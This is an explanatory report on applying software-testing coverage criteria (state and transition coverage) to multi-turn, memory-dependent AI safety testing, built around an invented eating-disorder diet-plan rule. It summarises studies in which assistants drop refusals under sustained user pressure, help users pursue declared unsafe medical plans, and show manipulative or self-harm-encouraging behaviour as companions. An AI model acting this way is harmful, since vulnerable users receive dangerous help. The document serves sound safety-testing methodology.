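# Coverage criteria for multi-turn conversations and stored memories in AI safety testing

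## Coverage in software testing and the parts of a conversation with memory

Coverage criteria are rules that software testers use to decide what a set of tests must exercise and to measure how much of it the tests have exercised. Testers need them because nobody can run a program on every possible input. The best-known criteria apply to program code, but others apply to systems whose response to an input depends on earlier events. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are systems of this kind, because their replies depend on the conversation so far and often on facts about the user stored from earlier conversations. To apply coverage criteria to an assistant, a tester lists the earlier events, orders of events and stored memories that might change a reply, then counts how many the tests have reached. Few researchers have done this directly. Most of the theory comes from software testing,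 and most of the evidence about conversations comes from safety studies with other aims.

### What a coverage criterion measures

*Coverage-Based Test Design* (Praphamontripong, 2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, defines a coverage criterion as a rule or group of rules that imposes test requirements on a set of tests. A test requirement is one specific thing that at least one test must exercise. In the slides' example, lollipops come in six flavours but only four colours, since cherry, strawberry and watermelon are all red. One criterion requires a taster to try every flavour, and another requires every colour. Someone who tries blue raspberry, sour apple, grape and watermelon has met four of the six flavour requirements (67% coverage) and all four colour requirements (100%). A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion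 it measures.

That fraction is the coverage ratio, the number of test requirements exercised divided by the number of feasible ones. Some requirements are impossible to meet, such as those to execute dead code, which no input can reach. Praphamontripong divides by all the requirements and accepts that 100% is usually unattainable. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international certification body for testers, divides by only the feasible combinations for one of its techniques, the decision table. Excluding infeasible requirements makes the ratio easier to read, since full coverage is then 100%, but it also lets testers inflate the ratio. For most criteria, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a requirement is infeasible, so a person has to judge which to exclude, and excluding an unmet requirement raises the ratio without any further testing.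 Testers should therefore report the excluded requirements along with the ratio.

Branch coverage is the standard example from code. ISTQB defines a branch as a transfer of control from one point in a program to another. This includes straight-line transfers, but the example here counts only the outcomes of decisions. In a code fragment from Praphamontripong's slides, *z* is set to *x* − *y* if *x* is greater than *y*, and to 2*x* otherwise. The decision has two outcomes, so there are two test requirements. A test with *x* = 5 and *y* = 3 exercises the first outcome and gives a coverage ratio of 1/2. A second test with *x* = 2 and *y* = 7 exercises the other and brings the ratio to 2/2.

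Now suppose the programmer made a mistake, and the specification called for subtraction whenever *x* is greater than *or equal to* *y*. With *x* = *y* = 4, the program returns 8 instead of 0. Both earlier tests still pass, and branch coverage is still 100%.

The main limit of every coverage criterion is that it shows only that some test has run an item, not that the item works. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, point out that testers must check a program's outputs against its specification, but that the result of the check does not affect the coverage figure. In principle, a suite could reach full coverage of a program that gives a wrong answer every time. In the mid-1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a criterion that would guarantee that a program had no errors left if it passed an adequate set of tests. According to Zhu and colleagues, it soon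 became clear that no computable criterion could meet Goodenough and Gerhart's conditions, and the field turned to practical approximations.

Coverage is still useful, mostly for revealing gaps. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, describe two ways in which missing tests let bad code reach users. In the first, no test ran the code, which coverage analysis finds easily. In the second, tests ran the code but missed an edge case, as with *x* = *y* above, which coverage analysis can hardly find at all. A high figure is therefore weak evidence of quality, though a low one is firm evidence that large parts of a product have had no automated testing. They consider human judgement about the uncovered lines more valuable than the percentage, but Google publishes rough levels for its own teams of 60% ("acceptable"), 75% ("commendable") and 90% ("exemplary").

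Those levels are an example of a criterion used as a stopping rule, one of two uses that Zhu and colleagues distinguish. A stopping rule gives a yes or no answer to whether the tester has done enough. The other use is measurement, in which the criterion assigns a set of tests a number between 0 and 1. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once somebody picks a threshold, which the mathematics does not determine.

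Researchers have already extended coverage from ordinary programs to neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers, many of which replace branches and statements with measures of a network's internal states, inputs or outputs. It lists the correlation between structural coverage and the actual goals of testing as an open problem. Coverage of conversations instead uses test requirements external to the network, which a tester can write into a script, such as a disclosure followed some time later by a request.

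### Systems whose response depends on what came before

The code fragment above gives the same answer for the inputs *x* = 5 and *y* = 3 whatever ran before. Many other systems respond according to earlier events, and the usual model for them is the finite-state machine. A finite-state machine is in exactly one of a limited number of states at any moment and can move to another when an event occurs.

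A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two events, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile. A push on an unlocked one lets one person through and locks it again. A push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked, and a second coin leaves an unlocked one unlocked. All four cases are transitions, including the two that don't change the state.

Mathur (2006), in *Test Generation from Finite State Models*, formally defines a finite-state machine as a set of inputs *X*, a set of outputs *Y*, a set of states *Q*, an initial state *q*₀ and two functions. The function δ takes a state and an input and returns the next state, so for a turnstile, δ(locked, coin) = unlocked. The function *O* takes a state and an input and returns an output, so the same push can have different results depending on the state. *O*(unlocked, push) is a passenger walking through,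 while *O*(locked, push) is nothing.

For this reason, a test of such a system is usually a sequence of events, as ISTQB notes, whereas a test of the code fragment was a single pair of numbers. Suppose a faulty turnstile fails to lock again after the first passenger. Pushing the locked arm doesn't reveal the fault, and neither does inserting a coin and pushing once. The fault appears only when the tester inserts a coin and then pushes twice.

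Mathur adds that testers derive tests from the machine drawn on paper but run them on the system that was built. This distinction is important for assistants because a simple diagram can help test a far more complicated system.

### An assistant with memory, as a tester sees it

The assistants discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to text. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 250 sources in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*. They describe conversational agents that track both recent dialogue and a user's long-term preferences, and they argue that evaluators have to judge such agents over whole dialogues as well as reply by reply.

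From the outside, a tester sees a message go in and a reply come out. A session is one continuous conversation, and its history is everything either side said before the current message. When the session ends, the history is gone and only the memory store carries over.

The memory store is the set of statements about a user, such as "The user is vegetarian", that the system keeps between sessions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for failures that stored memories cause, defines it as a set of textual statements {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ} that record preferences, attributes or past facts. Its test stores hold 4 to 16 statements, with a mean of 10.

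Systems write these statements at different times. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn of a conversation, and Claude at the end of each session. If a system extracts memories at each turn, a fact that the user mentions in the second message can be in both the conversation history and the memory store by the third. If it waits until the session ends, the store does not change before then, so a test exercises the memory system only if it closes the session.

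Systems also differ in how they read memories back. Pulipaka and colleagues report that many deployed systems use the simplest design, which places the whole memory store in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's messages. Some of the evidence comes from prompts that people extracted from commercial products, so this is partly an inference, and the companies can change the design at any time. Other systems use selective retrieval, which searches the store and inserts only the statements that seem relevant to the current message. Including the whole store means the model also receives irrelevant statements, while retrieval may miss a relevant one, leaving the model to answer as though the user had never mentioned it.

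Pulipaka and colleagues write the simplest design as a formula. The prompt *p* is the memory store followed by the user's query, and the reply *y* is a random draw from the model's distribution over replies, *y* ~ *f*(· | *p*). This basic formula has no separate term for earlier turns in the same session. A longer conversation needs one, which gives the fuller notation:

*f*(*y* | *M*, *h*, *x*)

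Here *x* is the current message, *h* is the history, *M* is the memory store, and *y* is the reply, which the assistant draws from the distribution *f*. Because *f* represents the whole assistant, including any search over memories, the notation fits both designs. Each turn adds its message and reply to *h*. Starting a new session clears *h* but not *M*.

In the comparison with the turnstile, the pair (*M*, *h*) corresponds to the state and *x* to the event. The comparison is loose in two respects. The turnstile has two states, whereas the possible histories have no practical limit, so a tester has to group them under a few labels before counting anything. The turnstile is also deterministic, but an assistant may give a safe reply and then an unsafe one to the same message with the same history and memories. Pulipaka and colleagues allowed for this by generating three replies for each sample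 in their failure tests. Exercising a case once is therefore even weaker evidence for an assistant than for code, because a branch that computed the right answer once will normally do so again on the same input.

### A worked example with six events

A general-purpose assistant with memory turned on, and six kinds of event, are enough to illustrate all the criteria.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
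| D | The user discloses a past eating disorder |
| M | The user expresses distress |
| T | The user switches to an ordinary task, such as rewording an email |
| A | The user asks for a strict diet plan |
| P | The user pushes back on a caution that the assistant gave |
| N | A new session starts |

The italic *M* in a formula stands for the memory store, while the plain M in a list of events stands for a message of distress.

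The safety rule concerns A, the request for a strict diet plan. Before any disclosure, the assistant may answer A as it would for any adult, with its usual cautions. After D, a safe reply leaves out any restrictive plan, including severe calorie limits, fasting schedules and targets for rapid weight loss. It addresses the concern behind the request, offers help that does not involve restriction, such as a pattern of regular meals, and suggests a doctor or a dietitian with experience of eating disorders. The rule still holds if the user changes the subject in between, pushes back or starts a new session. This rule was made up for the example because it is easy to state and most people would see its point. A real test would need clinicians to write the rule.

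The rule depends on what the user disclosed, so it also applies when the system never stored the disclosure. A strict plan in the next session is still unsafe for that user, although the fault lies in the system's failure to save the disclosure and the model may have handled the text it received correctly.

Three short sequences show where the disclosure can appear. If the user sends A as the first message, *M* and *h* are both empty, and an ordinary diet plan is acceptable. In the sequence D, T, A, *M* may still be empty, but *h* contains the disclosure and the email task that followed it. In D, N, A, *h* is empty at the moment of the request, and the disclosure is available only if *M* contains a statement such as "The user has had an eating disorder". The message *x* can be identical in all three sequences. A strict plan is acceptable in the first but unsafe in the other two, where the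 assistant has to find the reason in *h* and *M* respectively.

*Testing Event Sequences*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, also uses six events, which are the steps for connecting gauges, a satellite link and a motor in an automated factory. Operators could carry out the steps in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the system should respond safely to every one. When NIST's researchers reviewed reports of failures that involved sequences of events, they found that the trigger was generally one event happening before another, whether or not the two were adjacent. The rule for A has the same form, since D counts no matter how many messages ago it came.

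Unlike events in the factory example, events in a conversation may repeat or never occur. A user may express distress four times or not at all, so 720 counts only the conversations in which each event occurs exactly once. Some of those conversations are impossible. P needs an earlier caution to push back on, so a conversation that opens with P is an infeasible test requirement, which testers should remove from the list before computing a coverage ratio.

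## Why testing messages one at a time misses failures caused by history

The simplest way to test an assistant for safety is to send each message in a fresh session and judge the reply. In the notation *f*(*y* | *M*, *h*, *x*), the tester varies the message *x* while the history *h* and the memory store *M* stay empty. If a failure occurs only with a particular history or stored memory, no number of these tests will find it.

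### What message coverage leaves out

Let *r*(*M*, *h*, *x*) be the probability that the assistant's reply to message *x* breaks the applicable safety rule, given stored memories *M* and conversation history *h*. Per-message tests estimate *r*(∅, ∅, *x*), with no memories or history, for each message on the tester's list. Running every message gives 100% message coverage but no estimate of *r*(∅, *h*, *x*) for any non-empty history *h*.

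Two assistants could give identical replies to every opening message even though only one of them stops offering strict diet plans after the user discloses an eating disorder. A suite that tests messages one at a time uses only opening messages, so both assistants would get the same results however large the suite was, and the verdict would be wrong for at least one of them.

The faulty assistant could simply ignore history, so that *f*(*y* | *M*, *h*, *x*) = *f*(*y* | ∅, ∅, *x*) for every *M* and *h*. It would then give the same answer to A, the request for a strict diet plan, before and after D, the disclosure, although that answer is acceptable before D and unsafe after it. History can therefore cause a failure by making the reply worse, or by changing what counts as a safe reply even if the reply stays the same.

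Testing messages one at a time leaves many contexts untested, even in short conversations. Suppose that up to three messages, each of them D, M or T, come before A. Counting only the user's messages, there are 40 possible histories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and 25 of them contain a disclosure. Per-message testing tries A after only the empty history, where the stricter rule doesn't apply. Similarly, a test with an empty memory store cannot trigger a failure that a stored statement causes.

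Longer tests can still miss failures caused by history if the tester counts only messages. Each suite below is a single conversation containing all five kinds of message from the six-event example. The suites omit the sixth event, N, because it starts a new session and is not a message.

| Suite | Order of messages | Message coverage | History when A arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, A, P, M, D | 5 of 5 | T |
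| 2 | M, D, T, A, P | 5 of 5 | M, D, T |

An assistant that loses track of a disclosure once the user changes the subject would pass Suite 1, because the request for a diet plan comes before the disclosure, but it would fail Suite 2. The user's pushback (P) also tests different things, since the user argues with an ordinary caution in Suite 1 and with a refusal that the assistant should maintain in Suite 2.

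Pasting every turn of a conversation into a single message is an unreliable way to test how a particular model behaves in the real conversation. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 195 short conversations about everyday tasks. Across 16 models, the average share of conversations handled safely fell by only 1.21 percentage points, but the changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 10.77 points to a gain of 6.50, with nine doing worse and seven doing better. Pasting also removes the assistant's earlier replies, so the test can't show whether the assistant would have warned the user in time.

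### A fault that appears when two tests swap places

Software testers faced the same problem long before chatbots. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) describes a file system with four settings, each either 0 or 1. Six tests can cover all 24 combinations of values for pairs of settings (six pairs, four combinations each). By this measure, coverage is complete regardless of the order in which the tests run.

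Two of the settings matter for the fault. One chooses between reading and writing, and the other decides whether the operation starts from the last position or rewinds to the beginning of the file. The first four tests are:

1. read from the last position
2. read from the beginning
3. write from the last position
4. write from the beginning

Each operation continues to the end of the file, so test 4 leaves the file full and the position at its end. The fault appears when the next write starts from that position. In numerical order, test 3 runs before the file is full and passes. Test 4 then fills the file, but test 5 moves the system into a different state before another write can start from the end. If tests 3 and 4 are swapped, so the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, test 3 runs on a full file and exposes the fault.

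Test 3 makes the same call in both runs, and only the state differs. A tester who reset the file system before every test would miss the fault in all 720 possible orders, and starting a fresh session resets an assistant in the same way. Kuhn and colleagues had file systems and network protocols in mind, but their example applies directly to the diet-plan rule, where test 4 corresponds to the disclosure and test 3 to the request.

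In conversations, failures that depend on history come in at least three kinds. The facts that make a request dangerous may be spread over several turns. The assistant may refuse at first, then comply as the user keeps asking. Or a single earlier statement may determine the right response, and the assistant answers as if the user had never made it. One conversation can include more than one of these failures, and testers can rarely tell from the reply alone which occurred.

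### Information spread over several turns

The conversations in *DailySafe* have three or four user turns, usually with photographs, and the users mean no harm. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later proposes making a cold tomato dish on the same board, which now looks empty, though nobody has said it is clean. For each conversation, human reviewers checked that the crucial request looked harmless and that the danger came from earlier turns.

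A conversation counted as safe only if the model addressed the risk once the evidence was there and gave no unsafe advice at any turn. The share of safe conversations ranged from 2.91% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to 92.65% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, so its first place warrants caution, although GPT-6 Sol scored within 0.2 points of it. When Deng and colleagues replaced the photographs with written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models improved, so the low scores reflect difficulty with images as well as with history.

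Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of risk that builds up across turns that each look acceptable. They call it Conversational Risk Accumulation. A session *S* is a series of turns *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, where each turn is a message and its reply. The label *y*(*S*) is 1 if the whole session violates a safety policy, and a score *g*(*t*ᵢ) between 0 and 1 rates the risk of one turn on its own. Risk has accumulated if three conditions hold:

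- *y*(*S*) = 1, so the session as a whole violates the policy.
- The highest *g*(*t*ᵢ) is below τ, the level at which a per-turn filter would raise an alarm.
- Some other score *G*, which also reads the earlier turns, reaches its own alarm level θ.

The second condition is the formal version of 100% message coverage with no failures. It depends on the filter, because a lower τ catches more turns, so fewer sessions fit the definition, but it also raises more false alarms on ordinary messages. The third condition is weak because a *G* that gave every session the highest score would satisfy it. It must also require harmless sessions to stay below θ. Mishra and colleagues test for this by pairing harmful sessions with harmless ones on matching topics, all with eight user turns.

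They describe five ways risk can accumulate. In one, a user collects facts about a person that are harmless separately but together identify the person. In another, the session's purpose drifts in small steps from routine help to something the policy forbids.

The equal lengths correct a flaw that Mishra and colleagues found in CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 conversations. In CoSafe, every session with gradually accumulating risk has three user turns and every comparison session has one, so a program could separate them perfectly just by counting turns. Their own benchmark is limited because its main conversations are synthetic and it measures how well detectors recognise dangerous sessions, not how often assistants fail in this way.

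### Refusals that give way under pressure

AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, are well suited to studying the effect of persistence. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion character and a scenario designed to bring out one harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. One language model played the user and was instructed to apply pressure. Ten models, including that one, each played the companion, with instructions that did not reveal what was being tested.

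The researchers generated separate dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns for every setting, instead of cutting longer ones short. They counted a dialogue as unsafe if the companion showed the harmful behaviour at any point.

| Turns in the dialogue | Unsafe dialogues, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80% |
| 3 | 19.71% |
| 5 | 25.08% |
| 7 | 28.14% |

Failure rates varied widely between models. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.39% of dialogues and Qwen3-32B in 57.91%. Only 16.42% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues went wrong at the first reply, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the other 83.58%.

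Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer conversations but a much narrower range of cases. They used three open models and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up. They measured length by depth, the number of messages from both speakers after the opening request, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

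For the short conversations, they generated two replies at every step and two follow-ups to each reply, then judged every branch of the resulting tree. Judging every branch becomes impossible as the tree grows, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each combination of model and request. At the first turn, 85–100% of replies were safe, compared with 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101.

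The decline appeared in all six combinations of model and request, but two requests are too few to show how common it is. Llama Guard, an automated classifier, assigned all the labels, and Salmani and Lewis left human review to future work.

### Earlier context that the assistant forgets or ignores

A follow-up question that is harmless on its own can be unsafe to answer because of something the user said earlier. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) contains 500 medical conversations built around this situation, each with three user messages that stay the same however the assistant replies. In the first, the user describes a serious condition, asks for medication and states an intention to treat it without a doctor. In the next two, the user pursues the same aim in a different form, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe, and never withdraws the intention.

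Eight models completed all 500 conversations. GPT-4o labelled each reply by whether it helped the user carry out their declared plan, so a medical fact that would be acceptable in another context could be labelled unsafe here. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 (61.4%) later became unsafe.

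First-turn results can also mislead someone choosing between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The order reversed in this way for 4 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models.

Two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations, then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o matched their final labels on 94.3% of replies and, if anything, undercounted failures. In that sample, it judged that 54.7% of conversations that started safe later became unsafe, compared with 60.1% according to the physicians.

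After a safe first reply, the second reply was most often unsafe when the question was framed as education (75.5%) or as comparison with other people (79.9%), and least often when it was about getting the drug from a pharmacy (21.5%). This pattern is consistent with an assistant that responds to the wording of each question without taking account of the declared plan, although Jamil and Schmitt stress that their test does not identify the mechanism. The user's persistence in asking three times may also have contributed. The fall in unsafe replies at the third turn is evidence against a steady erosion of safety, but the third message often took a different form from the second, so the two turns are not strictly comparable.

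*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the forgotten statement by pairing dialogues that share their second and third user messages but differ in the first. One dialogue opens with a harmful aim and the other with a harmless one. In the paper's example, both users look at a picture of people near a cliff edge and ask which rocks might give way. One user first asked about safety precautions, while the other first said they wanted to push someone off. The assistant should help the first user and refuse the second. The 15 models tested often missed harmful intent that the user only implied, and often refused harmless users too.

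Assistants can also lose track of earlier turns when nobody is pressuring them. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn bookkeeping tasks, such as tracking stock across warehouses, with questions of constant difficulty. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When a program replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. Some of the loss may come from models building on their own earlier mistakes, which the summary also removed. The models were small or old and the tasks had nothing to do with safety, but the study still matters for testers because the logical coherence of the replies fell far less than their accuracy. A judge who read a single reply might have seen nothing wrong.

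### Whether history or repetition causes the failures

Something other than history might explain these measurements. A user who asks seven times has seven chances of getting an unsafe reply, and a user told to apply pressure may find better wording as the conversation goes on. If these two effects fully explained the measurements, testers could ignore history, send each message many times in fresh sessions, and add the more persuasive wordings to their list of test messages.

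Earlier pressure can affect a reply only through the history *h*, because the model has no other record of it within the session. So if past pushback makes an assistant more likely to fail on the same final message, that is an effect of history. Failures might instead come from a larger number of replies, each with its own chance of failure, or from final messages that are harder to handle safely.

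The companion study cannot rule out the first of these. Liao and colleagues found failures in 28.14% of seven-turn dialogues, and 16.42% of those dialogues failed at the first reply, which is about 4.6% of all the dialogues. If every later reply had carried the same 4.6% risk regardless of what came before, about 28% of the dialogues would have contained a failure by the seventh turn, almost exactly the measured rate. The match is partly luck, because some scenarios are harder than others, and first failures cluster in the second and third turns more than a constant risk would predict. Still, the rise in failures with dialogue length is not by itself evidence that history weakened the assistants.

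The long-conversation study avoids this problem because it gives the share of safe replies at each depth. If the risk were constant, that share would stay flat, but it falls. Better wording could still explain the fall. Salmani and Lewis reply that the simulated user's messages generally became safer, by the classifier's labels, while the assistant's replies became less safe. They acknowledge that a message the classifier labels safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. They also acknowledge that length, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's earlier replies all grow together, and that their automated user makes it hard to separate these from repetition. They describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence and do not claim that length alone causes it.

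To isolate the effect of history, an experimenter has to keep the final message fixed and change only what comes before it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, giving eight models 50 cybersecurity requests that could serve either defence or attack. They tested each request with no history and after an invented history in which the assistant had either refused the same request twice or accepted it twice. The models fully complied 75.3% of the time with no history, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. Both histories contained the same number of earlier answers and were followed by the same final request, so neither extra attempts nor better wording can explain the 23-point gap between them.

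Other designs vary a different part of the history:

- Şenol gave models the same user messages with and without their own earlier replies. On 48 maths problems, the final success rate of GPT-4o-mini was 0.896 without the replies and 0.688 with them. The two versions also differed in length, so the content of the replies may not be the only cause.
- Deng and colleagues kept the final request fixed in a smaller experiment with four models and changed whether an earlier turn had removed the danger. All four advised the user to go ahead more often when it had.
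- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, removed the accumulated history from a multi-turn attack and sent its queries as repeated single turns. They concluded that the failures depended on the history and that isolated prompts could not account for them.

TAF-MED falls between the two groups. Its messages are fixed, so the user doesn't adapt, but the second message differs from the first, and each model's own first reply stays in the history. Jamil and Schmitt note that giving every model the same safe first reply would better isolate the effect of the follow-ups.

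These controlled comparisons show that history matters, but not that longer conversations are generally less safe. When Yang and colleagues put a dialogue that broke the task into steps before a request, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, and even clearly harmless requests met with more caution. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In one set of experiments, safety rates rose from 53–61% with no earlier turns to 69–73% after twenty. Testers therefore cannot assume that the longest conversation is the least safe and test only that, or that an empty history is the safest.

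Repetition explains some failures, but multi-turn tests are still useful in those cases. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn automated searches for unwanted behaviour. The search that succeeded more often varied with the task and the model, but the multi-turn search always found additional failures in later turns.

A tester who also wants to know the cause can build the comparison into the suite. For the diet-plan rule, one conversation would be D, A and another D, A, P, A, both ending with the same request. The tester would run each many times and compare only the replies to the final A. If strict plans are more common in the longer conversation, the earlier refusal and pushback have made the assistant more likely to give one. If they are equally common, the longer conversation only gave the user more chances to get one.

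## Describing conversations as events and states

A coverage ratio needs a finite list of test requirements as its denominator, and the raw text of conversations does not provide one. People can disclose an eating disorder in any number of wordings, after any number of other messages, so almost every conversation history that a tester records is new. Because the number of possible histories has no practical limit, even a thousand well-chosen transcripts leave the ratio near zero.

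To get a usable list of states, testers group conversations with a function α that takes a memory store *M* and a history *h* and returns one label from a finite set of abstract states. State coverage is the coverage ratio with the feasible abstract states as its test requirements. Histories with the same label count as one state, even if their wording differs.

### From transcripts to labels

The work has five steps: choosing events, choosing state variables, writing labelling rules, labelling the transcripts and checking the labels.

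The safety rule is the natural source of events. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, show how to turn prose into a finite list of constraints. They study skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets. Each testable instruction becomes a constraint with a condition and a behaviour, in the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A language model proposes the constraints, and human auditors discard any that come from background text, merge duplicates and split compound ones. The 202 skill documents in the study yielded 4,283 constraints.

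The diet-plan rule has the same form: when a user who has disclosed an eating disorder asks for a strict diet plan, the assistant shall leave out any restrictive plan. The condition contains two events, the disclosure (D) and the request (A). The other four events (distress, a change of subject, pushback and a new session) are guesses about what might make an assistant lose track of the disclosure.

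State variables record what the tester wants to remember about the events so far. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) uses nine variables, including budget, location, time, corrections and comparisons, to study how people spread a request over several messages, though not to measure test coverage. If *C*ₜ is the set of variables that message *t* mentions, the state after that message is the union *C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₜ. Suppose a user asks for a light laptop for travel, then sets a limit of $900, then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message mentions neither travel nor money, but the state still contains both. Since each of the nine variables is present or absent, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible states.

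Tannenbaum applied the scheme to 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one variable appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the final message, so labelling only the final message would lose part of the state in about half of these conversations. But a union of variables across messages can only grow. That suits a disclosure, which stays true, but a topic needs a variable that can change back.

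Labelling rules determine which event a piece of text counts as. Tannenbaum's rules match explicit words such as "budget" or "weekend", so anyone can rerun them and get the same labels. They miss other wordings, which can bias the results in either direction. For example, a final message that restates the budget in words the rules don't include is counted as omitting it.

Keywords are even riskier for detecting an eating disorder. Most readers would take "I've been in recovery for two years and still can't keep a scale in the house" as a disclosure, but it doesn't name a disorder. A language model is more likely than a keyword search to recognise it, but less likely to label every transcript consistently. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the user's requirements change, reduces that inconsistency in judging replies by having a model extract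 specific evidence and ordinary code apply the pass and fail rules. A tester could label states in the same way. The model would answer one narrow question about each message, such as whether it states or clearly implies that the user has had an eating disorder, and code would update the state. The written rules still have to cover borderline cases, such as a question about a friend's disorder or a stored memory that says only "The user is careful about food".

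### Six states for the diet-plan example

Two variables are enough for a first model of the six-event example. Disclosure status records where the assistant can find the disclosure:

- *None*: it is in neither the current history nor the memory store.
- *Session*: it is in the current history only.
- *Stored*: it is in the memory store, whether or not the current history contains it too.

The second variable, topic, is either *ordinary* or *sensitive*. Three values times two values give six states.

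Each event updates the variables by a fixed rule. D makes the topic sensitive and changes the disclosure status from none to session. M makes the topic sensitive, and T makes it ordinary. A and P change neither variable, because the topic is meant to record the setting in which a request arrives. N clears the history and returns the topic to ordinary. N also sets the disclosure status to stored if the memory store contains the disclosure, and to none otherwise.

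These rules assume a system that writes memories when a session ends. In a system that writes them at every turn, D would lead straight to the stored state, and a conversation would reach the session states only if the system failed to save the disclosure or the user had turned memory off.

| Disclosure status | Topic | Shortest route | Correct response to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | Start of the first session | Ordinary plan with the usual cautions |
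| None | Sensitive | M | Ordinary plan with the usual cautions |
| Session | Sensitive | D | No restrictive plan |
| Session | Ordinary | D, T | No restrictive plan |
| Stored | Ordinary | D, N | No restrictive plan |
| Stored | Sensitive | D, N, M | No restrictive plan |

The model can already show which states a set of tests rarely or never reaches. In the 40 histories counted earlier, up to three messages, each of them D, M or T, come before A. When A arrives, 8 of the histories are in none–ordinary, 7 in none–sensitive, 19 in session–sensitive and 6 in session–ordinary. If a tester picked histories at random from the 40, nearly half the requests would come in session–sensitive, where the history contains the disclosure and the topic is sensitive. Only 15% would come in session–ordinary, where the user has disclosed the disorder and moved on to an ordinary task. None would come in the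 two stored states, because all 40 histories fit in a single session.

A conversation can also pass through a state without the request occurring there. The sequence M, D, T, A, P visits four of the six states, a coverage ratio of 67%, but the request for the diet plan occurs in only one. Counting which events occur in which states requires transition coverage.

### States that are too coarse or too fine

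An ideal abstraction would give two histories the same label only if the assistant was equally likely to fail after either. If *r*(*M*, *h*, *x*) is the probability of an unsafe reply, then α(*M*₁, *h*₁) = α(*M*₂, *h*₂) would imply *r*(*M*₁, *h*₁, *x*) = *r*(*M*₂, *h*₂, *x*) for every message *x*. States are too coarse when they violate this condition, though no tester can verify it for every pair of histories.

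Suppose the tester drops the topic variable and keeps only the three disclosure statuses. The history D and the history D, T now share the label "session". An assistant that forgets the disclosure after a change of subject responds safely to A after D but unsafely after D, T. The three tests A; D, A; and D, N, A would reach all three states, for a coverage ratio of 100%, but would not detect the fault.

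The six-state model is also too coarse in places. If a user discloses the disorder and the system fails to save it, the next session starts in none–ordinary, the same state as for a user who never disclosed anything. A strict plan is unsafe for the first user but acceptable for the second. The judge therefore has to see the whole trajectory, including earlier sessions, not just the state label. To make the ratio account for this case, a tester could add a fourth disclosure status, *lost*, for a total of eight states.

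The assistant's own earlier answers are missing as well. Yang and colleagues found that models complied with the same request far more often after a history of acceptances than after one of refusals, which suggests that earlier answers are worth adding as a variable. Giving this variable three values (no earlier answer, refused, complied) would turn six states into 18. Every new variable multiplies the number of states, so testers need evidence or a good reason for each one.

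Testers can check by experiment whether a state is too coarse. They take several different histories with the same label, follow each with the same request and repeat every conversation many times. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the state needs splitting. If they don't, the test gives no reason to split it, although another history with the same label might still produce a different failure rate.

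States can also be defined too finely. If the model distinguished 50 topics and counted messages from 1 to 100, it would have 3 × 50 × 100 = 15,000 combinations. A suite of 500 conversations with ten messages each could reach at most a third of them. The ratio would mostly measure the size of the suite. It would also provide no estimate of how often the assistant fails in a given state, since that takes repeated visits. At the extreme, every transcript has its own state, which is the problem the abstraction was supposed to solve.

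### A coverage score with no true denominator

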